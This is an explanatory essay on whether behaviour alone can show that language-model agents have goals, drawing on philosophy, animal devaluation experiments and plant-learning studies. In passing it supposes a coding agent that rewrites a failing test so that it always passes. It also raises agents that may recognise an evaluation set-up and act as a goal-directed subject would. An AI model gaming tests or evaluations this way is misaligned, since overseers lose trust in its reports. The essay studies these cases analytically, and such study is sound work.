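# Can behaviour alone show that a language model has goals?

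## What it means to say that a language model has a goal

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, after learning from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. Many companies now run these models as agents, meaning that software carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. People who use these agents say that an agent wants something, tries to do it or pursues it. This assumes that agents are goal-directed, meaning that they act in order to bring about some outcome. Philosophers and biologists have argued since the 1940s about what goal-directedness is and how an observer could detect it, at first in animals and self-steering weapons.

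Suppose a programmer gives an agent a faulty program and a set of automatic tests the program should pass, and tells the agent to fix it. The agent runs the tests and four fail. It rewrites a function, and two still fail. It undoes part of the change, looks up the documentation for a library, replaces the library call with other code and runs the tests again. On the eleventh attempt every test passes and the agent stops. The programmer tells a colleague that the agent wanted the tests to pass and kept trying until they did.

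### Three things the programmer might mean

The most cautious reading is that the agent behaves *as if* it had a goal. Biologists often talk this way. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed offspring. A biologist may say that the rats know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them, but mean only that evolution has produced behaviour that fits this description. On this reading, the programmer's remark summarises eleven attempts and leaves open what produced them.

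A bolder reading, called interpretationism, is that the agent really has the goal, and has it *because* attributing the goal is part of the best way to explain and predict what it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes this as roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. The view's best-known source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the method of prediction behind it the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of the circuits, or from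 the program, but in practice asks what a good player who wanted to win would do. Dennett held that when this method works well, there is no further fact about whether the system has beliefs and desires, so a system that the method reliably predicts does have them. As Okasha notes, this means that Dennett draws no sharp line between real and "as if" goals.

The intentional stance works well for the coding agent. Knowing only that it "wants the tests to pass", the programmer can predict that it will look for another library if the first is missing, and that it will not spend its time renaming variables. But a single good prediction is an easy standard to meet. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a stricter version of the stance, due to Goldstein and Lederman, in which the attributed beliefs and desires must form a coherent and fairly simple set that predicts the system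 accurately.

Representationalism is a stricter view, on which an agent has a goal only if some state inside it represents the outcome and helps to cause the action. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, say that such a state must carry information, be able to have effects, have a content that the world can match or fail to match, and play the right role in the workings of the system. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that language models may well have rich internal representations, but find it unclear whether these contribute to behaviour in the way that would make them beliefs or desires.

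The two views can agree about a case but differ about what settles it. Beckmann and Butlin imagine that a user mentions a personal detail early in a conversation and the model brings it up later. An interpretationist can say on that basis that something in the system formed a belief and used it. A representationalist may be inclined to agree, but will also want to find the state that carried the detail forward.

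The two views can also disagree. Training might have left the coding agent with many habits, such as changing a line when the test report names it, trying another library when the same error appears twice, and writing a closing message when the report contains no errors. Enough such habits could produce all eleven attempts, even if nothing in the agent represented the tests passing. A representationalist would then deny that the agent had the goal of making the tests pass. An interpretationist would say that it did, provided that attributing the goal continued to predict the agent's behaviour well in new situations.

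None of these readings requires the agent to be conscious. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that psychologists routinely speak of unconscious motives and attitudes, and that researchers explain animal behaviour in psychological terms without first deciding whether the animal has experiences.

### Persistence and plasticity

The most thorough attempt to define goals by behaviour alone came out of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulating machines. It aimed to say what a hunting falcon and a heat-seeking missile have in common without mentioning minds, designers' intentions or evolutionary history. Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel gave the idea its standard philosophical form, which rests on two notions that Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that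 outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome.

The missile meets both conditions. It can reach the aircraft from many directions, and it turns when the aircraft turns. The coding agent meets them too, since it found another approach when the first library failed. Much of the account's appeal is that an observer can check this from outside, by moving the target or removing the library.

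A marble released inside a bowl also passes the test, which is a problem. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* follows the attempts to exclude the marble. Nagel saw that without some further condition, nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would have a goal and the concept would be useless. He therefore required the variables governing the system to be independent of one another. The marble fails this condition because the laws of physics tie the force pushing it back to how far it has moved. Bedau answers that slightly more complicated pendulums meet the condition. If a weight hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, two independent variables govern its motion. If the condition instead asks for two independent *restoring* forces, a steel weight with a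 magnet underneath meets it. Nagel's later version required the system's own structure, and not the laws of nature alone, to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, so that the balance would end if someone took the system apart. This doesn't exclude the marble either, because smashing the bowl would also end its balance.

One could reply that whether something has a goal depends partly on the observer's interests, and that the marble lacks one because nobody cares where it ends up. Bedau finds this implausible because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest no human, and a person who cares about the marble does not give it a goal by caring. Bedau thinks the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

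The account has a second weakness, which matters more for language models. Many systems aim at outcomes they never reach, which makes it hard to infer their goals from their behaviour. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits both the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird. This is underdetermination, where the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. The natural solution is to add that the cat would pounce if a mouse appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of turning this solution into a definition either run into counterexamples or become empty.

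Even if the coding agent succeeds, its eleven attempts fit several goals equally well: repairing the program, getting a clean test report, or producing the kind of work log that a diligent programmer would produce. Changing the situation can rule out some of these goals. If the agent has permission to edit the tests and rewrites a failing test so that it always passes, it was probably not trying to repair the program. Varying the situation is therefore very useful for telling possible goals apart, even if it never yields a definition of a goal.

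Okasha concludes that a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal "heavily underdetermined", and that theorists would do better to appeal directly to internal factors. A further reason to do so is that people drop goals, change them and act erratically, so persistence can hardly be why everyone counts human action as goal-directed. Okasha tentatively suggests that goal-directed processes share an inner state that represents the end point and helps to cause the process. In the simplest arrangement, the system compares that state with its present condition and acts to reduce the difference. Okasha allows that if no such common factor is found, "goal-directed" processes may have nothing in common except how they strike human observers.

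Other theorists have tried to add conditions to the behavioural pattern itself. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama consider how an action begins and ends as well as how it copes with disturbance. The action should start in relation to the goal, and it should stop because the system registers success or gives up for a coherent reason. This would be useful to check in the coding agent. An agent that stops because the tests passed looks identical to one that stops because it has run out of attempts if the tests happen to pass on the last allowed attempt.

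### Two questions about behaviour

Disputes about goals in machines often confuse the question of whether having a goal is just a matter of behaving in certain ways with the question of whether behaviour can be good enough evidence of an inner state. Someone who thinks goals are inner states can still infer them confidently from what a system does, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever without thinking that an infection is a fever.

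The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed that a process is goal-directed when an internal program guides it. Nagel objected that people reliably judge which processes have goals without observing the program, so the definition should be behavioural. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how observers can tell that it is. Mayr could be right about what makes a process goal-directed even if everyone relies on behaviour to identify such processes.

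Interpretationists answer yes, or nearly yes, to whether behaviour alone can show that a language model has goals. They still value more observation, because an attribution that predicts well on ten tasks may fail on the eleventh, but they don't require examining the model's internals. Representationalists answer no, and so does anyone persuaded by Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies. For them, the main question is how strongly behaviour supports the inference that a model has goals.

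Behaviour is sometimes strong evidence of a goal. Okasha suggests counting an animal's behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. It is hard to know when behaviour meets that standard. Experiments showed that *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, finds its way to prey by following a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in its field of view, which happens to trace the most direct route. Yet the result looks very much like planning, because the spider appears to scan the terrain before setting out and then detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way. Flexible behaviour in plants raises the same doubt. Okasha does not expect anyone to find fully explicit behavioural criteria, because the link between inner representations and outward behaviour is too indirect.

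A language model's behaviour, unlike a spider's, may look goal-directed because the model learned from text written by people who had goals. Shevlin sets out arguments on both sides. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that we can predict human behaviour so well from beliefs and desires because beliefs and desires exist. The same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot whose answers we can predict by treating it as a helpful assistant. But a system trained to continue human writing would sound purposeful in any case. A model's statements about itself are especially weak evidence. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put one in charge of an office vending machine, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin nonetheless doubts that imitation explains everything, because companies have trained current assistants into stable roles, and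 these systems search the web and operate other software, which is more than stitching together familiar phrases.

A model's actions are therefore better evidence of its goals than its statements about them, but actions can also mislead. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, draw on the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. A model may succeed at a task because something similar appeared in its training data, then fail when a trivial detail changes. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend using new test materials and careful controls, and examining the model's internal workings.

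### How a language model works, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given "To be or not to", it computes a probability for every possible next token, and "be" will probably score highest. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. During training, typically on trillions of words, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Millière and Buckner call the result a capable but hardly useful completion engine. Further training on example conversations, and on people's rankings of alternative answers, turns it into an assistant.

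The fact that a system built this way was trained to predict tokens does not show that it cannot have goals. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later training and treats the objective that shaped the network as a full description of what the network does. Researchers have to investigate how the network arrives at its predictions.

The place to investigate is the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from those numbers. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A verb that follows "The keys to the cabinet" must agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Researchers record the activations for many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict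 the label from the activations alone. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

That does not show that the network *uses* the information. Researchers can test this with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the system or its surroundings that reveals what the behaviour depends on. When one group erased the information about number from the activations and left the rest alone, the model became worse at making its verbs agree, which is good evidence that it had relied on that information. An intervention can also test whether a mistake came from a false representation. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe's output at that moment is "plural", researchers can push the activations towards "singular" and see whether the model then writes a singular verb.

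Some probes trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they were detecting something other than truth. Friedman and Duede report that later work has addressed many such worries, but they raise a more general one. A probe may be unable to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, which is acting on an assumption for practical purposes without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by looking at how someone acts across contexts as the stakes and the evidence change. If that is right, researchers need behavioural evidence to interpret findings about internal states, just as they often need internal evidence to interpret behaviour.

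A probe alone would settle very little about the coding agent, because the instruction to make the tests pass is in the text the model reads, and its activations will almost certainly carry that information whether or not it has a goal. A more informative experiment would change the candidate state so that it represents a different outcome, leave the written instruction as it was, and check whether the agent's varied efforts now converge on the new outcome. If they did, the state would be functioning as a goal, whereas a change only in what the agent says about its aims would be much weaker evidence.

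### What would have the goal

So far "the agent" has meant three things: the trained model, which is a fixed set of weights; the character that the model plays, such as a helpful assistant; and the whole system, made up of the model, its instructions, its tools, its record of earlier steps and the software that runs the loop.

It is awkward to attribute goals to the model itself, because its weights stay the same throughout a conversation, and the same weights produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a film villain in another. Beckmann and Butlin report that David Chalmers denies that the model is what has mental states, partly for these reasons, and that Goldstein and Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what a model does across all its uses.

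Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains where the characters come from. People write for a purpose, so a network can predict text better if it infers what sort of person is writing and what that person wants. Andreas argues that models do represent these properties of the likely author, and that the representations shape the text much as a person's intentions shape speech. This complicates the representationalist's search. A novelist's brain represents a murderer's aims, and those representations influence every line the murderer speaks, but the novelist does not want anyone dead. Similarly, a state inside a model that represents an outcome and steers the text could reflect a character's goal rather than the model's own.

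Researchers disagree about whether characters have goals of their own. Keeling and Street (2026) describe an "illusionist" position, which holds that characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. Shevlin raises a difficulty for the view that the model is merely playing a role. In the theatre, the actor's real intentions explain why the character behaves so coherently, so a theory that denies the model any mental states needs another explanation for its characters' coherence.

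Mechanistic evidence gives some support to the view that goals belong to the characters a model plays. Beckmann and Butlin review experiments in which adding a particular pattern to a model's activations shifted its apparent personality across unrelated topics. In one study, researchers found a pattern that tracked how much a model favoured a task. When the model played its usual assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When it played a malicious character, the pattern became strong for the fraudulent email. The pattern seems to represent the current character's preferences, which suggests that a goal found in one character need not carry over to another.

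In the abstract of a talk for the Simons Foundation, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that users are dealing with "quasi-agents" that have "quasi-desires", and that these agents are virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin object that a service may switch models partway through a thread. The new model receives the transcript but has to build its own internal states from it, using different weights. If the service switched models after the sixth attempt at the coding task, a goal written in the instructions would persist, but one that existed only in the first model's activations would not.

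The programmer observed the whole agent, so the remark about wanting the tests to pass may most naturally refer to that. On Butlin's account, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many language-model agents arguably meet this standard. To have desires, a system must also, among other things, have a coherent set of goals that it acquired through learning, but most of these agents get their goals from their designers.

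Attributing the goal to the whole agent also leaves open how much the language model contributes. The surrounding software might have a rule that sends the report back to the model and asks for another attempt whenever a test fails. The persistence would then come from that rule, and the model would be supplying a series of guesses. Deleting the rule would show whether the attempts continue.

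## Rats and devalued food: a behavioural test for goals

The coding agent's eleven attempts could have come from a goal or from a large set of habits, and the programmer could not tell which by watching it work. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it. Or it may press because food followed pressing in the past, so that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) reports that theorists defended both explanations for most of the twentieth century without an experiment that could distinguish them.

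The habit explanation goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this account, the animal keeps no record of what the reward was. As Perez and Dickinson (2019) point out in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, a later change in the reward's value therefore cannot affect the response until the animal responds again and receives the altered reward. Psychologists call such a response a habit. By contrast, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an action is goal-directed if both it reflects knowledge of the relationship between the action and its consequences and the animal wants the outcome at the moment of choice.

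### The devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, either sugar or grain pellets. The rats also received the other type regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. Nelson reports that the rats earned 50 pellets when every press produced one, then another 50 when about one press in nine did.

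The experimenters then took the lever away and paired one of the foods with stomach illness until the rats would no longer eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back and counted presses without delivering any food. In both experiments, the rats that would no longer eat the earned food pressed less than those that would no longer eat the free food.

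The procedure rules out other explanations. Rats in both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one food, so sickness or a general loss of appetite cannot account for the difference. The lever was absent during the illness, so the rats could not connect it directly with feeling sick. And because no food arrived during the test, they could not learn by pressing that the lever now led to something unpleasant. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets arrived, and pressed less only once the pellets returned. An unpleasant result can weaken a habit, so only the test without food shows what a rat already knew. Adams and Dickinson delivered food again afterwards to check that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

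Habit alone cannot produce this result, because both groups had the same history of pressing and reward and so would have pressed equally. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times, for example that the lever produces grain and that grain is now disgusting.

Perez and Dickinson express the strength of the tendency to press as (*I* × *g*) + *h*, where *g* is the strength of goal-directed control and *h* is the strength of the habit. *I* is 1 if the rat still values the food and 0 if it does not. An S-shaped function turns the total into a probability of pressing. Devaluation removes *g* and leaves only *h*, so the drop in pressing reflects goal-directed control and the remaining pressing is habit. Perez and Dickinson add the two terms because of a 1983 experiment in which devaluation reduced pressing in one group of rats but not in another. The rats that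 responded to devaluation still pressed as much as the rats that ignored it, which suggests that they had the same habit with something added.

The experiment also narrows down what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Adams and Dickinson's rats evidently knew which kind of pellet the lever produced, because an aversion to the other kind had less effect on their pressing. But a rat that wanted only to relieve its hunger would also stop working for pellets it could no longer eat, so the experiment doesn't rule out that goal.

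A rat may also fail the test even though it has a goal. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for a sugar solution, with the order reversed for half the rats. Straight after a session with sugar, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. The next day, with no sugar available, the first group performed the final action less often than the others but the opening action just as often. In a second experiment, the opening action declined too if the rats had tasted the sugar again after being ill. It seems that a rat has to taste the food again to learn that it no longer likes it, and until then the actions earlier in the sequence reflect the old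 value.

Balleine and colleagues explain the immediate fall in the final action differently. They attribute it to Pavlovian learning, in which an animal comes to react to a signal for food whether or not the reaction helps it get any. This is a problem for the test because such reactions also weaken when the food loses its value. A drop after devaluation therefore shows that the food's value affects the behaviour, but not always that the animal knows its action produces the food.

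### How an action becomes a habit

Adams found in 1982 that long training can make rats insensitive to devaluation. As Nelson describes the experiment, rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one per press, and half the rats at each level then acquired an aversion to the food. In a test without food, the averse rats with 100 rewards pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but the averse rats with 500 rewards pressed as much. When the food returned, averse rats at both levels pressed less, so the rats with 500 rewards had also learned to dislike the food, even though they had kept pressing in the test without it.

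In a follow-up, Adams gave some rats a lot of free food with no lever present, but let them earn few rewards. These rats also became insensitive to devaluation, so repetition was not the only cause.

The reward schedule also matters. Perez and Dickinson note that the first attempts to find a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats all failed, and all used interval schedules. On these schedules, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food, so more pressing brings more food. When experimenters later matched the two kinds of schedule for how often a press produced food, only the ratio-trained rats were sensitive to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat learns what its action does by experiencing that more pressing brings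 more food. After long training it presses at a nearly constant rate, so it no longer has that experience and pressing becomes a habit. Decades earlier, Dickinson had concluded more generally that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it.

However, long training doesn't reliably have this effect. Nelson cites experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats trained on several responses and rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extended practice. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking some. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation.

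The evidence in people is weaker still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that apparent habits in one widely used experiment arose because the procedure had not properly devalued the reward. People who still want the reward somewhat will keep working for it, which will look like habit.

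When a highly trained rat ignores devaluation, its behaviour does not show whether it has lost the knowledge that pressing produces a particular food or still has that knowledge but isn't using it. Nelson describes an experiment in which researchers temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats whose pressing had become habitual. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again, which suggests that the knowledge had survived and that the infralimbic cortex had been suppressing it.

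### Weakening the link between action and outcome

Another test changes what pressing achieves but leaves the food as attractive as before. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a typical version. The experimenters divide each session into one-second periods, and a press has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. They then start giving the rat the same pellets, also with a 1-in-20 chance, in every second when it does not press. Pressing now makes no difference to how many pellets the rat gets. In the comparison sessions, the free pellets have a different flavour from the earned ones, so the rat gets just as much free food but still has to press for one of the flavours. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals usually press less once the reward comes regardless of what they do.

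In a harsher version, called an omission schedule, the action prevents or delays the reward. Nelson describes an experiment in which rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then supplied free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats that had earned 120 pellets per lever pressed that lever less. Those that had earned 360 pressed both levers equally, although they got less sugar as a result.

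Using both kinds of test can reveal cases that either would miss alone. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, experimenters reactivated rats' memory of a lever-pressing task and gave some of them a drug that interferes with memory. The drugged rats still responded to changes in the food's value, but they seemed much less sensitive to changes in the effect of pressing. Their pressing would have counted as goal-directed on a devaluation test alone, but it may have been a Pavlovian reaction.

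### Do animals in the wild meet the criteria?

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these methods into a standard for explaining an animal's behaviour through its beliefs and desires, which philosophers call intentional explanation. They argued that such an explanation needs experimental evidence that the animal acts on both a belief that its action causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action achieves, and for the desire by changing the outcome's value.

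Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that this standard was too strict and paid too little attention to how animals evolved and live. One of their examples was an experiment by Hershberger in which chicks kept approaching a food bowl even though approaching made them less likely to get the food. Heyes and Dickinson had taken this as evidence that the chicks were not acting on a belief that approaching would get them food. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks still reached the food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief.

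Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. As the signal stopped predicting food, the pecking died away. But once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, it made the pigeon start pecking again. The record is good evidence against a rational explanation of the pigeon's pecking. It is weaker evidence about the chicks, because it applies to them only if their approach follows the same pattern.

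Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about belief, because one can always give up some other assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave an example that counted against their own position. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to want sugar water more. If their behaviour didn't change, the experimenter might conclude that they had no goal. But rats adjust only if they have previously consumed both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty, so failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it.

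Finally, Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal's beliefs and desires might cause behaviour that is not a rational means to what it wants, so behaviour could fail the test and still come from a mental state. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this possibility but asked how anyone would recognise such a case. Showing that the behaviour suits the animal's natural surroundings is not enough, because evolution can produce suitable behaviour without any reasoning by the animal. People can describe even a sunflower turning to the light as wanting something, so Heyes and Dickinson thought researchers had to specify when such descriptions are *un*acceptable. They seem to be right, because in the wild approaching food nearly always gets an animal closer to eating it. An animal that understands this will therefore behave like one that is merely drawn to food. An observer can tell them apart only when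 approaching food no longer brings the animal closer to it, or when the food is no longer worth having.

### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

The same reasoning could apply to the coding agent, and some published work comes close. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and switched the goals in their instructions, for example between maximising profits and minimising emissions. Part of the analysis sorted the agents by the goal they stated at the end, and those that had drifted because of switching alone almost always described a mixture of the two goals. But changing instructions is different from devaluation, and this part of the analysis relied on the agents' own statements. *AgentHabit* (2026) studies "habits" in agents, but uses the word for tendencies that recur across tasks, such as how thoroughly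 an agent checks its work.

The version psychologists use with people is a closer model. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned that tilting a vending machine left or right produced different rewards, and had to answer six questions in a row correctly to show they had learned it. The experimenters then told them that one reward was now worth fewer credits, and let them keep tilting the machine without seeing what came out.

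Suppose researchers train a coding agent on many programming tasks. One command produces a report on the program's speed, another produces a report on its memory use, and each report earns the agent the same score in training. The researchers then make two copies of the model. They train one copy on documents from which it learns that speed reports have become worthless, and the other on matching documents about memory reports. This training includes no programming tasks and doesn't mention the commands. Both copies then return to programming, where the commands are available but produce no reports. If the first copy requests fewer speed reports than the second, it has combined what the command does with what the report is worth. If the two copies make the same requests, they may be using the commands out of habit.

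The researchers would then need to check that each copy had learned that its report was worthless, as Adams and Dickinson checked their rats' aversions. They could also run the other test by having the software supply speed reports whether or not the agent asked for them. An agent that had requested the reports to get them should stop asking.

In some ways this would be a better experiment than the original, because the two copies, unlike two rats, would be identical until the documents changed them, and the researchers could repeat the test thousands of times. But a negative result would be just as hard to interpret. A model may learn a fact from documents and fail to use it during a programming task, much as the rats kept working for sugar until they had tasted it again.

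It is less clear what the test shows about preferences. The simplest way to devalue the speed report would be to add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that the report is now worthless, and the agent would very likely stop requesting it. A rat that has been ill after eating grain no longer wants grain, but the agent might have no lasting preference about reports and just be acting on its latest instructions. Removing the sentence and starting again would help to show this, because if the agent went back to requesting the report, the change in its behaviour would have depended on the instructions. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises the related concern that telling people about a change in value may itself prompt them to think about consequences, and so hide habits they would otherwise show.

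Training on documents avoids this problem but creates another. A hungry rat wants food before any experiment begins, and illness changes how the food tastes to it. The agent's score adjusted the model's weights during training, but the agent need not want the score, or even represent it, when it later chooses a command. The documents might therefore teach the model that speed reports are worthless to *people*, and the agent might stop requesting them because it predicts what a competent programmer would do.

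Unlike the rats, the agent may also have been trained on descriptions of devaluation tests, which are easy to find online. It could then recognise the set-up and respond as a goal-directed subject would. Renaming the commands and reports would make recognition less likely, but the experiment's design would be the same.

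## Plants: flexible behaviour without a nervous system

Anyone can describe Heyes and Dickinson's sunflower as wanting light. Some biologists and philosophers go further and argue that plants literally learn, anticipate and decide. The philosopher Patricia Churchland expressed the more traditional view: "If you root yourself in the ground, you can afford to be stupid."

Plants are a hard test for behavioural evidence because they have no brain or neurons. A psychologist watching a rat press a lever can assume that the rat has the kind of organ that produces beliefs and desires in people. Without that assumption, an argument that plants have beliefs and desires has to rely more on their behaviour.

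Plants are flexible, if flexibility means reaching the same outcome by different means when conditions change. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2019), in *Are plants cognitive?*, describe an experiment in which Gruntman and colleagues grew *Potentilla reptans*, a creeping plant, among simulated neighbours that competed with it for light. When the neighbours were dense but about as tall as the plant, it grew upwards. When they were dense and tall, so it couldn't escape upwards or sideways, it grew more leaf area, which helps a plant live in shade. When they were tall but sparse, it grew longer runners and spread sideways. Most observers would think an animal was pursuing a goal if it switched between three ways of getting food like this.

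### Habituation in *Mimosa*

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when something disturbs it. If the disturbance is harmless and keeps happening, the plant gradually stops folding them. Psychologists call this habituation if it isn't explained by tiredness or dulled senses, and they regard it as one of the most basic forms of learning.

Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, tested habituation by repeatedly dropping potted plants 15 centimetres. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, the plants went through seven series of 60 drops, with the drops five or ten seconds apart. The leaves began to reopen during the first series and had stopped closing by the end of it. Plants kept in dim light habituated faster than plants in bright light and stayed habituated for longer. This makes biological sense, because a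 folded leaf catches less light and that loss harms a plant most in the shade. Some plants stayed habituated for 28 days.

A *Mimosa* may stop closing its leaves because they are worn out. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) describes an older experiment that addressed this possibility. The experimenter let drops of water fall on a *Mimosa* until it stopped responding, then touched the same leaflet with a finger. The leaflet closed, so it could evidently still move. But a finger may press harder than a drop of water, and a half-exhausted leaf might respond only to the stronger stimulus. Gagliano and colleagues likewise found that habituation to being dropped did not extend to a different disturbance, but that result could also depend on the relative strength of the two stimuli.

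*Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* describes an experiment that avoids the problem. Roots in an electric field turned towards the negative electrode, but the response weakened after about three hours. After 17 hours the experimenters reversed the field without changing its strength, and the roots immediately turned again, so they had not lost the ability to respond.

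The evidence for habituation in plants is fairly good, but it does little to show that plants have goals. An effect that lasts four weeks shows that being dropped changed the plant in some lasting way. That change could make the leaves less likely to fold without representing the drops as harmless, or representing anything at all.

### Can peas learn by association?

In associative learning, a previously neutral stimulus comes to produce the response that another stimulus already produces. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tested 45 pea seedlings for this kind of learning. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe, so it eventually had to grow into one of the two arms. Peas grow towards blue light, so the light took the place of Pavlov's food, and the breeze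 from a small fan took the place of the sound.

Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and light were then on together for half an hour, and the light stayed on alone for a final half-hour. The fan and the light were always in the same arm for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for the others. The light moved between the arms from session to session, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear.

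On the fourth day, the experimenters gave 26 seedlings the fan without the light, placing it so that it predicted light in the arm where the light had *not* last appeared. The other 19 seedlings received neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last been. Of the 13 seedlings trained with the fan and light always in the same arm, 8 grew into the arm the fan predicted, as did 9 of the 13 trained with them always in opposite arms. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, most of those trained and tested during the day phase of their daily cycle also grew towards the fan, but those trained at other phases did not.

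If every seedling would otherwise have followed the last light, then 17 out of 26 going the other way is a large effect. But if each seedling were equally likely to grow in either direction, 17 or more would go that way about one time in twelve. So the result also fits the hypothesis that the seedlings learned nothing from the fan, and that it merely disrupted their growth towards the last light, leaving the direction to chance. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, calls this possibility "fan-induced amnesia". A pilot study had shown that the fan neither attracted nor repelled seedlings, but that study had lights in both arms, so it did not test whether the fan disrupts growth towards a light on one side.

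Markel repeated the main experiment with more plants and stricter scoring. In the original study, the two experimenters had also scored the seedlings. Markel put the plants in random order, and an observer who took no other part in the work scored them. Among seedlings trained with fan and light together, Markel compared 61 that received the fan on the last day with 60 that received nothing. Among those trained with fan and light apart, the numbers were 42 and 40. In both comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about a third of the time or more.

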